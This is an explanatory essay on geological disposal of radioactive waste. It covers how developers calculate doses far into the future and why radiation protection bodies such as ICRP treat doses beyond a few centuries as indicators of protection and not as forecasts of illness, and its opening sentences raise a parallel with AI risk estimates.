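# Far-future radiation doses from waste repositories as indicators, and whether AI risk estimates can be read the same way

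## Geological disposal and how its future doses are calculated

Geological disposal means permanently burying radioactive waste in rock, at least a few hundred metres underground. Many countries plan to use it for spent nuclear fuel and other wastes that stay hazardous for many thousands of years. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the Finnish government gave the company Posiva a licence in October 2026 to run the world's first geological repository for spent fuel, at Olkiluoto in western Finland. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) gives the repository's capacity as 6,500 tonnes of uranium and puts the start of construction 22 years before the licence.

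Before a government licenses a repository, the developer calculates the radiation dose that someone living nearby might receive from it in ten thousand, a hundred thousand or even a million years. Nobody who relies on these far-future doses will live to check them, and international radiation protection bodies treat them as indicators of how well the repository protects people, not as measures of future illness. Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) also attach numbers to futures that nobody has observed. Whether they can be read in the same way depends on what goes into a calculated dose.

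Three organisations supply most of the concepts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a group of specialists who recommend how to protect people from radiation. John Dunster and Bo Lindell, two of its veterans, wrote in an editorial printed with ICRP's *Radiation Protection Recommendations* (1998) that it has "very little formal constitutional status" and owes much of its influence to the people who worked for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, draws on ICRP's advice in safety standards that states can adopt as their own rules. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy democracies, helps member countries compare how they handle matters such as waste disposal.

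### Why the waste stays hazardous

Nuclear waste contains radionuclides, atoms with unstable nuclei that sooner or later decay and give off radiation. An atom of a given radionuclide has the same chance of decaying in the next second however old it is. Call that chance λ. If there are N₀ atoms at the start, the number left after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt)

and half of them have gone after ln 2 / λ, the half-life. The number of decays per second, λN, is the activity, and its unit is the becquerel (Bq).

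The half-life of tritium, a form of hydrogen, is about 12 years, while that of iodine-129 is 15.7 million years and that of uranium-238 is 4.5 billion years. These figures come from *Generic Post-closure Safety Assessment* (2016), by the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) and its subsidiary that was planning a British repository. For the same number of atoms, a radionuclide with a longer half-life is less active but stays radioactive for longer. After ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the atoms remain. A radionuclide with a half-life of 10,000 years has therefore almost gone after 100,000 years, when more than 99% of the iodine-129 is still there.

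Many radionuclides decay into other radionuclides. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years and would soon disappear from the waste if nothing replaced it. But it is continually produced by thorium-230, which has a half-life of about 75,000 years and itself forms in the decay chain of uranium-238. Radium can therefore matter more in a repository after several hundred thousand years than it did at the start.

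The waste can harm people from outside the body, mainly through gamma rays, or from inside it, if they swallow or inhale radionuclides. Some of it is also chemically toxic. Its radioactivity declines over time, whereas a stable poison remains equally toxic forever. NEA's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) concludes from this that the demands on a repository are greatest early on, when the waste is most radioactive. It also concludes that spent fuel never becomes intrinsically harmless, since part of the hazard persists past a million years.

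### Why it goes deep

Planners gather long-lived solid waste into a small space and keep it there while it decays, rather than diluting it. ICRP calls this strategy "concentrate and retain". A surface store can do this, but only while people guard, repair and fund it, and its staff receive some radiation in the meantime. ICRP also reviewed more permanent alternatives in 1998. It thought disposal in space or in solar orbit questionable on technical and economic grounds. Transmutation, which would turn long-lived radionuclides into shorter-lived ones, had not yet been shown to be feasible and would presumably leave some waste to bury anyway. Low-level waste was dumped in the north-east Atlantic until 1982, but the parties to the London Convention prohibited sea dumping of all radioactive waste from February 1994. The remaining option was deep rock, and researchers had studied salt, granite,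 clay, basalt and volcanic tuff.

Burying the waste deep in rock screens people from direct radiation and makes accidental digging into the waste much less likely. Erosion, ice sheets and changes in climate can transform the surface within tens of thousands of years, but they have far less effect several hundred metres down. Developers also look for sites without valuable ores or geothermal water, because these would give later people a reason to drill. Posiva's tunnels lie 400 to 450 metres deep in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

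The IAEA's safety requirements, *Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2011), set four aims for disposal: to contain the waste, to isolate it from the places people use, to slow the movement of any radionuclides that escape, and to keep the consequences of any that reach those places acceptably low. The IAEA considers complete containment for all time neither practicable nor necessary, given that the hazard declines. After several thousand years, some escape of the longest-lived and most mobile radionuclides may be inevitable. A repository can therefore leak and still do its job if the leak is small and late enough, so its size and timing have to be calculated.

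### The barriers

A repository relies on several kinds of barrier to keep radioactive material from reaching the surface. The innermost is the waste itself, which is solid fuel or glass. Both dissolve very slowly in the oxygen-poor water that engineers expect at depth. A metal container encloses the waste; Posiva uses iron and copper. In many designs, the container is surrounded by a buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, which limits microbial activity and cushions the container against rock movements. Backfill and seals close the tunnels, which would otherwise give water an easy route upwards, and the surrounding rock is the final barrier.

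How much each barrier contributes depends on the site. Salt deposits contain almost no water to carry radionuclides away. In many clays, water hardly flows, so radionuclides can move only by diffusion, the slow spread of dissolved atoms from higher to lower concentrations. Water can flow through fractures in hard rocks such as granite, so the Finnish and Swedish designs depend on copper containers that should stay intact for a very long time. There, the rock contributes mainly by keeping the chemical conditions around the copper stable. NDA expects a copper container with walls 50 mm thick to last much longer than 100,000 years in such conditions.

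Containers also help to deal with the heat. For some centuries, fresh waste is hot enough to disturb the surrounding rock and water in ways that are hard to model. If the container stays intact until the waste has cooled, these disturbances have no effect on what escapes, and the analyst can begin the release calculation when conditions are more stable.

The IAEA requires that safety not depend unduly on any one barrier or process. If a container corrodes faster than expected, the clay, the rock and the slow dissolution of the fuel should still leave a margin of safety. An assessor can test this by assuming in the model that a barrier fails.

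### Safety without caretakers

The IAEA also requires designers to rely on passive safety as far as they can. Once closed, a geological repository must keep protecting people without guards, pumps, repairs or funding.

One reason not to rely on continued care of a repository is that any measure that depends on later generations may lapse, and the chance that it has lapsed grows every year. If, as an invented example, the care of a site had a one in a thousand chance of failing permanently in any given year, the chance of failure would be about 63% over 1,000 years, and failure would be nearly certain over 10,000 years. The other reason is that it would be unfair to later generations. The people who used the electricity should deal with the waste, and a repository that needed constant attention would pass that duty to people who had no say in creating the waste.

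People can still watch over a passively safe repository. *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013), which sets out ICRP's recommendations, divides the life of a repository by how much "watchful care" it receives. There is direct oversight while workers are placing waste. After they seal the tunnels, there may be indirect oversight through monitoring, limits on land use and record-keeping. Eventually there may be no oversight because people have forgotten the site, and the design has to work then too.

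There is a respectable argument for delaying closure of a repository. According to NEA, keeping it open leaves later generations free to retrieve the waste, either to use it as a resource or to deal with it in a better way. One British design for intermediate-level waste allowed for an open period of up to several hundred years. But delay also obliges those generations to staff the site and decide when to close it, and it adds the risk that the institutions in charge will not last. NEA treats the balance between freedom and burden as a matter of social judgement. However long closure is delayed, the repository must eventually work without people.

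### Doses, constraints and risk

The main quantity in these calculations is effective dose, which is based on the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Specialists multiply that energy by a factor for the type of radiation (alpha particles count twenty times as much as gamma rays) and by another for the sensitivity of each organ, then add up the results for all the organs. The total is expressed in sieverts (Sv) or, for convenience, in millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert.

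Everybody receives some radiation from nature. *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), from the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA, gives the latest United Nations estimate of the worldwide average as about 3.0 mSv a year. Radon and thoron, radioactive gases that people breathe in, are major contributors, according to a 2024 press release from UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information office. NDA used a British average of 2.23 mSv a year.

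The IAEA sets a limit of 1 mSv a year for a member of the public from all planned sources of exposure together. Because a repository is only one of these sources, the calculated dose from natural processes affecting it should not exceed a lower dose constraint of 0.3 mSv a year, about a tenth of the average natural dose. The ICRP recommends the same figure. The dose is calculated for a representative person, an assumed individual typical of the most exposed people, whom older documents call the critical group.

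Accidental digging or drilling into the waste has separate dose criteria, because nobody can say how likely it is. If the intrusion would expose people living around the site to less than 1 mSv a year, the IAEA does not ask for further precautions. Between 1 and 20 mSv, it asks for reasonable efforts at the design stage to make intrusion less likely or less harmful. Above 20 mSv, the developer has to consider another way of disposing of the waste, such as putting it deeper.

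Both bodies also state the ceiling for natural processes as a risk constraint, a yearly probability of serious harm of about 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The bridge from dose to risk is a rule of thumb that radiation causes roughly 5% harm per sievert. In other words, a person who receives 1 Sv at a low rate has about a 5% chance of serious harm, mostly fatal cancer, and smaller doses carry proportionally smaller chances. The dose constraint then converts as follows:

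0.3 mSv a year = 0.0003 Sv a year

0.0003 Sv × 0.05 per Sv = 0.000015, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

At 5% per sievert, the dose constraint of 0.3 mSv corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 67,000. NDA used a slightly higher factor, 6% per sievert, which gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the constraint and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the British natural background. Conversely, a risk of exactly 10⁻⁵ at 5% per sievert corresponds to 0.2 mSv. The dose and risk constraints therefore agree only in order of magnitude, and IAEA itself gives the risk constraint as "of the order of" 10⁻⁵. The conversion also assumes that a sievert will cause the same harm in the future as it does today, which ICRP considers reliable for only a few generations.

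Risk, unlike dose, can include events that may never happen. The assessor multiplies the dose in each possible course of events by the probability of that course, adds up the products and applies the harm factor. A dose of 3 mSv with a one-in-ten chance of occurring in a given year adds as much to the risk as a dose of 0.3 mSv that is certain to occur. For some events, however, there is little to base the probabilities on.

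### Safety assessment and safety case

Developers do this work in a safety assessment, a systematic analysis of how a repository could evolve, what doses could follow and how uncertain the results are. Analysts start from an understanding of the site and sort the possible futures into scenarios. ICRP defines a scenario as one possible combination of processes that could lead to radiological consequences. One example is slow corrosion followed by transport in groundwater. Other scenarios could involve an earthquake that shears the containers, or a borehole drilled by people who don't know the repository is there. The analysts model each scenario and calculate its consequences. They then vary the inputs to see which ones affect the results, and usually repeat the process as better data come in.

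The safety assessment is part of the safety case, which is all the argument and evidence that the repository is safe. A safety case can also draw on evidence that involves no dose calculation, such as the quality of the engineering, the known history of the rock, or natural deposits that have behaved as a repository should. It has to list the remaining uncertainties and explain how the developer will deal with them. The IAEA requires the developer to submit and update it step by step, from early planning to closure. In Finland, the regulator STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years since 2000 supervising and assessing Posiva's project, and STUK still proposed in August 2026 that the company update its long-term safety case once the repository is running, according to Xinhua.

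### From a failed container to a dose

Analysts calculate a dose with a chain of models, each of which takes its input from the one before. NDA's 2016 assessment used such a chain. Britain had not yet chosen a site, so the analysts invented a plausible one with hard, fractured rock under layers of sandstone. They assumed the spent fuel would be in copper containers, each surrounded by a bentonite buffer.

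The chain starts with the failure of a container. If everything goes as expected, the copper outlasts the few hundred thousand years for which the analysts thought it sensible to calculate, so there is no dose to report. To get a dose they could calculate, they assumed that the clay around one container is not dense enough, which lets sulphide-producing bacteria thrive in it. The sulphide corrodes the copper, and the container fails at some time between 50,000 and 500,000 years after closure. NDA did not estimate how likely such a fault is. All the later results in the chain are conditional on it happening.

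Water then reaches the fuel. Some of the radionuclides have collected at the boundaries between the fuel's grains and dissolve at once. Modellers call these the instant release fraction. The others come out only as the fuel dissolves, which can take hundreds of thousands of years. Water can also hold very little uranium or plutonium, which further limits their release, but it can hold as much iodine or chlorine as the waste is likely to supply.

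Radionuclides then diffuse through the wet clay of the buffer. Many of them stick to its mineral surfaces, a process called sorption that delays them while they decay. Iodine-129 and chlorine-36 do not stick, and caesium-135 sticks a little.

In the rock, flowing water carries the radionuclides along fractures. Some can soak into the solid rock on either side and lodge there. NDA ran the model without this effect, then with it in a zone only 1 mm thick beside each fracture. Including the effect substantially reduced the amounts of nickel-59, caesium-135 and radium-226 that reached the sandstone above, but hardly changed the amounts of iodine-129 and chlorine-36.

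Whatever survives the journey enters the biosphere, meaning the soil, water, plants, animals and human habits through which radioactivity can reach people. NDA modelled two endings. In one the groundwater seeps out along at least a kilometre of coast, and people take in traces through fish, shellfish, spray and crops. In the other somebody sinks a well into the contaminated sandstone and uses the water for drinking, for animals and for irrigation. For the well, the yearly dose D from one radionuclide is

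D = (H / F) × r

Here r is the activity that arrives each year, in Bq, and F is the volume of groundwater that flows past the well each year, in cubic metres. H is the yearly dose that people would receive if every cubic metre of well water contained 1 Bq. It depends on how the body handles the radionuclide, how much people drink and eat, and what they grow. Assessors have to set these habits by convention, usually based on the present-day pattern. F is the product of the cross-section of the contaminated plume, the ease with which water passes through the sandstone, and the slope that drives the flow. Because F is in the denominator, a slower-flowing aquifer gives a higher dose for the same leak.

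Because the inputs are uncertain, NDA used the Monte Carlo method. It ran the model 2,000 times for each type of waste, drawing a new value for each uncertain quantity every time, and averaged the results. The average can be misleading. For the well, it was higher than 95% of the individual results during roughly the first 200,000 years, because a few runs that combined early failure with fast transport pulled it up. The analysts chose a single value for how easily water flows through the aquifer, and so for the dilution, and used it in every run.

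The average risk from a failed container of ordinary reactor fuel stayed below 10⁻¹² a year through the coast. Through the well, it was far higher but still well under one in a million a year, with a first peak at about 170,000 years. Most of the risk through the well came from iodine-129 and chlorine-36, because they decay slowly, dissolve easily, and aren't held back by clay or rock.

### The same leak in two bodies of water

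Invented round numbers show how much the last steps can matter. Suppose that 10⁷ Bq of iodine-129 reaches a body of water every year and mixes evenly into 10⁵ cubic metres. Each cubic metre then contains 100 Bq. A person who drinks 0.6 cubic metres of it a year, or about 1.6 litres a day, takes in 60 Bq. The dose factor for swallowed iodine-129 is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per Bq, so the dose is

60 Bq × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per Bq = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv = 0.0066 mSv a year

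This is about a fiftieth of the dose constraint. In another case, the same iodine enters only 10³ cubic metres of water a year, perhaps because the person draws on a small aquifer instead of a lake.

| | Large body of water | Small body of water |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 arriving each year | 10⁷ Bq | 10⁷ Bq |
| Water it mixes into each year | 100,000 m³ | 1,000 m³ |
| Concentration | 100 Bq per m³ | 10,000 Bq per m³ |
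| Intake from drinking 0.6 m³ | 60 Bq | 6,000 Bq |
| Calculated dose | 0.0066 mSv a year | 0.66 mSv a year |
| Risk at 5% per sievert | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year |

The second dose is more than twice the constraint of 0.3 mSv, although nothing underground has changed. The container failed at the same time, the clay and rock held back just as much, and the same quantity of iodine came up. The dose exceeds the constraint when the volume of water is below 2,200 cubic metres a year. In this example, whether the design meets the criterion therefore depends on the size of a body of water that may not exist yet.

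A calculated dose is therefore conditional. It is the dose a person would receive if the container failed at a given time, iodine arrived at a given rate and mixed into a given volume of water, and the person drank that water every day. The multiplication is not in dispute, but it does not show whether these conditions will hold.

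## Why a calculated dose stops measuring harm after some centuries

Suppose every condition in such a calculation held: the container failed when predicted, the iodine mixed into the assumed volume of water, and someone living near the repository 100,000 years from now received 0.3 mSv a year. It would still be unclear how much illness this dose would cause. Better geology would not remove this doubt, because researchers derived the rule of thumb of 5% per sievert from people of the recent past.

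ICRP developed an argument from it in a series of reports between 1985 and 2013. Put together, the steps are these:

1. A dose stands for harm only through a link that researchers have estimated from present and recent populations.
2. Medicine, habits and human characteristics will change, and nobody can say whether a given dose will then do more harm or less.
3. After a few generations, a calculated dose therefore no longer measures health detriment, the total harm to health expected from a dose.
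4. The present generation still owes people in the future at least the protection it gives itself.
5. It expresses its own protection in dose and risk constraints, so it applies the same constraints to the far future.
6. The result indicates how well the repository protects people. It does not forecast how many will fall ill.

### How a dose stands for harm

In Publication 26 (1977), ICRP introduced health detriment as an estimate of the harm an exposure does to people and their descendants. The estimate assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold below which radiation is harmless.

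Researchers estimated the link between radon and lung cancer, for example, by studying miners, who breathed in a lot of radon, and later householders in Europe, North America and China. In its 2007 general recommendations, Publication 103, ICRP found that the two kinds of study agreed remarkably well. That is good evidence about the people studied. But radon is far more dangerous to smokers than to non-smokers, so the estimate would have been different in a population that had never smoked. It would also have been different if there had been a reliable cure for lung cancer.

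Effective dose is a rough measure of harm even for people alive today. ICRP recognises that the best estimate of one person's risk requires the doses to that person's organs and risk models specific to the case. Effective dose therefore never could predict what will happen to an individual. A far-future dose also loses its link to the average risk in a population that somebody has studied.

The 2011 consultation draft of ICRP's report on geological disposal, by Weiss and colleagues, gives the fullest account of why the tie between calculated dose and harm will weaken. The draft is evidence of how the task group reasoned, but ICRP did not necessarily adopt every sentence. The group argued that scientists may revise the relationship between dose and effect, as they have before, and that people may become better or worse at curing the illnesses that radiation causes. It thought it impossible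 to predict the direction of either change.

Risk estimates may be wrong because the science is mistaken or because people change over time, but only the second reason explains why a calculated dose stops measuring harm after some centuries. Changes in medicine, diet, lifespan and the human body build up as the centuries pass. A scientific error in the figure of 5% per sievert would apply equally to a dose received tomorrow and one received in 100,000 years. When ICRP lowered its estimate of heritable harm and raised its estimate for breast cancer in 2007, leaving the figure for cancer as a whole almost unchanged, it was correcting estimates for people already alive.

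Two invented cases illustrate the effect. If doctors could cure nine in ten of the cancers that now count as serious harm, the risk per sievert would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%, and a dose of 0.3 mSv a year would carry an annual risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If people became three times as sensitive to radiation, perhaps because some other condition had weakened them, the risk per sievert would rise to 15% and the annual risk would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second risk is thirty times the first, although the dose is the same.

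ICRP does not say precisely when a calculated dose stops measuring harm. It sometimes gives a few generations, which might mean a century, and sometimes several hundred years. The difference hardly matters for deep repositories, because the risk can peak long after both. In NDA's calculation for a faulty container, the risk through the well first peaked at about 170,000 years.

### What the present owes the future

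ICRP holds, on moral grounds, that far-future doses should still be calculated even if nobody can convert them into illness. *Radiological Protection Policy for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (ICRP Publication 77, 1997) adopted the principle that people in the future should have "at least the same level of protection as the current generation". Governments accepted something similar that year in the Joint Convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, which aims to protect people now and in the future, and to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. The UK's Health Protection Agency also made equal protection an important principle of its advice on solid waste disposal.

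The principle of "the same level of protection" is ambiguous. It could mean that future people suffer no more harm from the waste than people would accept today. Nobody can check this, because the link between dose and harm is unknown for people that far in the future. It could also mean that future people receive no higher doses than people would accept today, whatever harm those doses cause. Or it could mean that the designers take as much care over future people as they would over their own neighbours.

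ICRP mostly judges the protection of future generations by dose. Roger Clarke, then its chairman, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2000) that protecting them to at least the present level implies using the current dose and risk constraints as indicators. This is reasonable, but equal protection doesn't require it. Someone who defined protection as avoiding harm, and who expected people to become more sensitive to radiation, would want a stricter constraint for the future.

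The 2011 draft by Weiss and colleagues adds that the further ahead the present generation's obligations lie, the less able it is to guarantee that it will meet them. The obligations do not shrink, so a designer must aim for the same protection in year 100,000 as in year 100, while admitting to much less certainty of achieving it.

### From counting future harm to doubting the count

ICRP's *Principles for the Disposal of Solid Radioactive Waste* (Publication 46, 1985) extended the ICRP system from limiting doses to limiting risks, because exposures from buried waste may or may not happen. It also discussed how much weight to give to future detriment and when to stop adding up future doses. In both cases ICRP assumed that there was an amount of future detriment to weigh or cut off, and it adopted the idea of dose as an indicator only later.

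The collective dose is the average dose in a group multiplied by the number of people in it. Over long periods, tiny doses can add up to alarming totals. If a million people each receive 0.001 mSv a year, 1/300 of the dose constraint, their collective dose is 1 person-sievert a year. At a risk of 5% per sievert, that means one case of serious harm every twenty years. If the leak and the population stay the same for 100,000 years, the total is 5,000 cases. Whether this total is believable depends on the size of a future population and how its members respond to radiation.

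By 1997, ICRP had become wary of such totals. In Publication 77, it still held that small individual doses were no reason to ignore the collective dose, but it wanted analysts to be ready to split the total into blocks covering limited ranges of dose and time, and to examine the uncertainty of long forecasts. According to the central paragraph, which Clarke's article in the IAEA Bulletin reproduces, forecasts of collective dose need critical examination beyond several thousand years, and forecasts of health detriment beyond several hundred. The shorter horizon for detriment makes sense because forecasting detriment requires both the dose and the link between dose and harm.

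ICRP Publication 81 (1998), on the disposal of long-lived solid waste, does not treat calculated far-future doses as forecasts. As Clarke explained two years later, doses and risks, as measures of health detriment, cannot be forecast with any certainty beyond a few hundred years. Developers can still estimate them for longer periods and compare them with suitable criteria, as an indication of whether the repository is acceptable given what they currently understand about it. Clarke wrote that these estimates "must not be regarded as predictions of future health detriment".

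This has been the core of ICRP's position ever since. Publication 81 also reduced the role of calculation in optimisation, the search for the site and design that keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. ICRP described optimisation as a "judgmental, essentially qualitative process".

In Publication 103, its general recommendations of 2007, ICRP warned that effective dose loses its direct connection to health detriment after a few generations, because society, habits and human characteristics evolve. ICRP nevertheless kept the maximum for long-lived waste at 0.3 mSv a year, even after revising the estimates of detriment it had used in its previous recommendations. Weiss and colleagues also cite paragraph 265 of the 2007 recommendations for the point that exposures in the distant future are so uncertain that assessors have to treat them as potential exposures, meaning exposures that may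 never occur.

### What the 2013 report added

ICRP Publication 122, the report on geological disposal by Weiss and colleagues, has the most explicit wording. ICRP recommends that dose or risk estimates for times beyond several hundred years "should not be regarded as direct measures of health effects". Instead, they represent "indicators of the protection afforded by the geological disposal facility".

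The report also recommends that, in the very long term, dose and risk criteria be used for "the comparison of options rather than a means of assessing health detriment". The purpose of the 0.3 mSv constraint is still not entirely clear, because the same paragraph requires the safety case to demonstrate that any releases will meet the regulators' criteria, then warns that applying numerical criteria strictly may be inappropriate in the distant future.

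Weiss and colleagues warned more broadly in the 2011 draft that the scientific basis for dose and risk assessments themselves becomes questionable at very long times. In the final text, they wrote that the basis for assessing detriment to health becomes uncertain. This revision confines the doubt to the step from dose to illness, although the final text does say that rock, barriers and biosphere will also evolve less predictably.

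ICRP also recommends applying the constraint without giving doses less weight because they lie far in the future. It may doubt what a distant dose would do to people, but it does not treat those people as less important. Economists, by contrast, commonly discount future costs. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a cost 1,000 years away counts for about 1/21,000 of the same cost today, so a dose of 0.3 mSv would count as roughly 0.000014 mSv. Under such a rule, practically no leak from a deep repository could affect a decision.

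A repository's life is divided into periods of direct, indirect and no oversight. In the 2011 draft, direct oversight is expected to last at least tens to hundreds of years after operations start. Indirect oversight may later end gradually, or abruptly because of something like a war. ICRP still considers a forgotten repository a functioning facility, so the dose constraint continues to apply. Its expected releases count as planned exposures, meaning exposures that result from something people set up on purpose.

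Oversight also affects whether anyone can check a dose. When a plant discharges diluted waste into a river, the authorities can measure the release and intervene if it is higher than expected. ICRP had already pointed out in Publication 81 that nobody can count on such checks for buried waste, because knowledge of the site may disappear. Being able to check a dose is separate from knowing what harm it would cause. If people remembered a repository for 5,000 years, they could keep measuring the doses from it, and the measurements might confirm the calculation, but the early twenty-first-century risk estimate of 5% per sievert might no longer be any use for predicting illness from those doses.

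For severe disturbances that the design does not cover, Weiss and colleagues' 2013 report allows the designer to make a simplified calculation and compare the result with ICRP's reference levels, which are a few millisieverts a year for a lasting situation, or 20 to 100 mSv in the first year for an emergency. The comparison gives "an indication of the robustness of the system", meaning its ability to keep protecting people when parts of it fail or assumptions prove wrong. The report's sentence about indicators of protection does not mention robustness, so on ICRP's wording, a low calculated dose for the expected course of events is not a sign that the system would survive an unexpected one.

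### The 2026 report on near-surface disposal

In January 2026, ICRP (2026) announced that Publication 159, on surface and near-surface disposal of less radioactive waste, was available. John Takala (2026), who chaired Task Group 97, which wrote the report, described it in *Overview of Publication 159* as a companion to the 2013 report.

The new report keeps the 0.3 mSv dose constraint and the 10⁻⁵ risk constraint for the expected evolution of a facility, and it is consistent with ICRP's earlier caution about what these constraints can decide. In *Implementation of the ICRP Recommendations for Surface and Near Surface Disposal* (2026), Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the task group, explained that compliance with the dose criteria should not by itself compel anyone to accept or reject a facility, and that exposure estimates become increasingly uncertain in the longer term. In the abstract, ICRP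 states that for the distant future and for unlikely scenarios, optimisation needs support from robustness and defence in depth (several layers of protection).

The argument that dose loses its connection with health detriment does not reappear in the abstract or in either presentation. One likely reason is that it matters less for this kind of waste. Near-surface facilities mostly hold radionuclides with half-lives under thirty years, and Minon says these need to be contained for several hundred years. Most of the hazard is over before the link between dose and harm becomes doubtful, and operators limit the long-lived radionuclides they put into these facilities.

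### Keeping the old number or using none

The step most open to challenge is the one from not knowing the future link to keeping the present constraint. In the 2011 draft, Weiss and colleagues argued that because nobody can predict the direction of change, efforts to protect the far future have to be "entirely guided by the current understanding" of health effects. But not knowing the direction of a change does not make today's value the best guess. Suppose the link is as likely to become ten times stronger as ten times weaker. The average of the two is

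(10 + 0.1) / 2 = 5.05

times today's link. A designer who wanted to keep the expected harm at the level that people now accept would then need a constraint about five times stricter, roughly 0.06 mSv a year. Someone who was confident that medicine would go on improving could argue just as easily for a laxer constraint than today's.

Counting on better medicine would let the people who produced the waste leave part of the work to future doctors, when a passively safe repository is supposed to spare later generations such work. It would also be risky, because in many of the futures where people have forgotten the repository, they have probably lost much of their medicine too. A war that destroys archives is likely to destroy hospitals as well.

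The case for a stricter constraint is harder to dismiss. One answer is that any factor used to tighten it, including ten, would be invented, so the adjusted constraint would only look better founded. Another is that ICRP has never tied its criteria closely to the link between dose and harm, even for people alive today. In 2007, ICRP kept its upper reference level of 10 mSv a year for radon although its estimate of risk per sievert had changed slightly, citing continuity and practicality. In the editorial printed with ICRP's Publication 81, Dunster and Lindell recall their colleague Bill Pochin's remark about protection standards: "if a number is right, twice that number is not wrong". If that is the tolerance, the risk per sievert could double or halve without requiring a new constraint. The tolerance would not cover a tenfold increase, which ICRP's argument does not rule out.

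Using no number would leave designers without a dose limit for nearly the whole period in which a deep repository is likely to leak, although it would be more honest in one respect, because nobody could mistake the number for a forecast of deaths. It would also discard useful information, since much of a calculated dose doesn't depend on medicine, including how many becquerels escape, when they arrive, how much water they mix with and how much energy they would deposit in a human body. If twice as much iodine escapes, the dose doubles, whatever doctors can cure by then.

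The task group made a similar point in the draft. A designer can compare ways of protecting people in the far future, or judge whether the protection would be acceptable by today's standards, without knowing how healthy those people will be. The calculated dose can be understood as an estimate of how much radiation people like us would receive if they lived there then. Applying the risk factor of 5% per sievert gives an estimate of how much harm that radiation would do them. Both estimates keep their meaning however much people change, but they stop describing the people who will actually live there.

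This may explain why specialists continue to express far-future results as health risks. When the UK's Health Protection Agency consulted on how to measure the health impact of repositories after closure, it offered three options: dose, fatal cancer risk and detriment-adjusted risk, which counts other serious harm as well as deaths. Every respondent who addressed the question agreed with detriment-adjusted risk. This is the measure that ICRP's argument undermines most directly as a forecast, because it includes the doubtful link between dose and harm, but it is unobjectionable as a statement of what the same exposure would do to people today.

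Using dose instead of risk does not entirely remove the dependence on current judgements about harm, because effective dose weights each organ by how much harm radiation is now thought to do there. ICRP updated these weighting factors in 2007. Such judgements can affect even a simple comparison of two designs. Suppose one design gives 0.2 mSv a year, nearly all from iodine in the thyroid, and the other gives 0.1 mSv a year from radium, which settles in bone. By today's factors, the second design is twice as good. But if people in the future could easily cure thyroid cancer and not bone cancer, the second design would do more harm. This problem does not arise when both designs release the same radionuclides in the same proportions, because any change in the factors then changes both doses by the same proportion.

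## Why growing uncertainty weakens dose criteria

Analysts cannot calculate a far-future dose exactly, which is a reason for caution separate from ICRP's argument about medicine and human biology. A calculated dose depends on what happens to the rock, the groundwater, the land surface and people's habits, which generally become harder to foresee further into the future. Eventually the range of possible doses is so wide that comparing it with the constraint of 0.3 mSv a year reveals little about the repository.

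### How far ahead the rock, the water and human habits are predictable

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Handling of Timescales in Assessing Post-closure Safety* (2004) includes a schematic diagram of how long each part of a disposal system stays predictable, on a scale from 100 to 1,000,000 years. The host rock at a well-chosen site stays predictable longest, and geologists can foresee its broad features for 100,000 or even a million years. The engineered barriers also remain fairly predictable for a long time. Groundwater is less predictable because changes in climate affect its flow, especially near the surface. The surface environment is less predictable still. The habits that bring people into contact with radioactivity are the least predictable, and are highly uncertain even a few years ahead. The actual times depend on the site and the design.

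Rock is so predictable because geologists can read a long record of its past. For example, researchers measured heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen in water held in the Opalinus Clay formation. They compared the measurements with preliminary models in which diffusion alone had moved the water's constituents for half a million to two million years. NEA took the comparison as evidence that diffusion controls what moves through this clay and would also control the movement of escaped radionuclides. We have no similar record for predicting what people will eat in 100,000 years.

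A dose calculation needs every one of these parts, so the least predictable ones largely determine how uncertain the result is. Suppose, as an invented example, that analysts know the amount of iodine coming through the rock to within a factor of 3 either way, its dilution in groundwater to within a factor of 10, and the effect of people's habits also to within a factor of 10. The dose is the product of the three. If the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the squares of their logarithms add up:

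√((log 3)² + (log 10)² + (log 10)²) = √(0.23 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.49

The dose is then uncertain by a factor of 10^1.49, or about 31, in either direction. Further drilling could remove all doubt about the rock and show that it holds back nearly all the waste, but the factor would fall only to 26.

### Falling hazard and growing uncertainty

NEA gave two reasons in 2009 why uncertainty usually grows with time. Scientists have fewer observations of slow processes and rare events than of fast and frequent ones, and some processes matter only over long periods. For example, uplift and erosion may be irrelevant to an assessment covering a thousand years but may have to be included in one covering a million.

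Some uncertainties, however, shrink with time as the disturbances that cause them die away. Digging the tunnels and putting hot waste into them disturbs the rock, and conditions can take up to a few thousand years to settle. Once the waste has cooled, heat-driven processes stop and no longer add uncertainty. An analyst may therefore be able to predict conditions around the waste more confidently for 10,000 years after closure than for 200 years after it. In the still longer term, geothermal activity could make the temperature uncertain again.

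Radioactive decay is the most predictable part of the system, but researchers still revised the half-lives of selenium-79 and tin-126 in the decade before NEA's report. Over time, decay makes the waste less hazardous, while the calculations become less reliable. IAEA's *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994) therefore concluded that detailed calculations become both less meaningful and less necessary the further ahead they go.

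It is uncertain how much less necessary dose criteria become over time. Researchers have estimated when the waste will be only as toxic as natural uranium ore, and most estimates lie between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand years, depending on what exactly they compared. These comparisons cover only how harmful the material could be and don't account for the barriers between it and people. The IAEA therefore considered them useful for showing which timescales matter, but not a substitute for a safety analysis.

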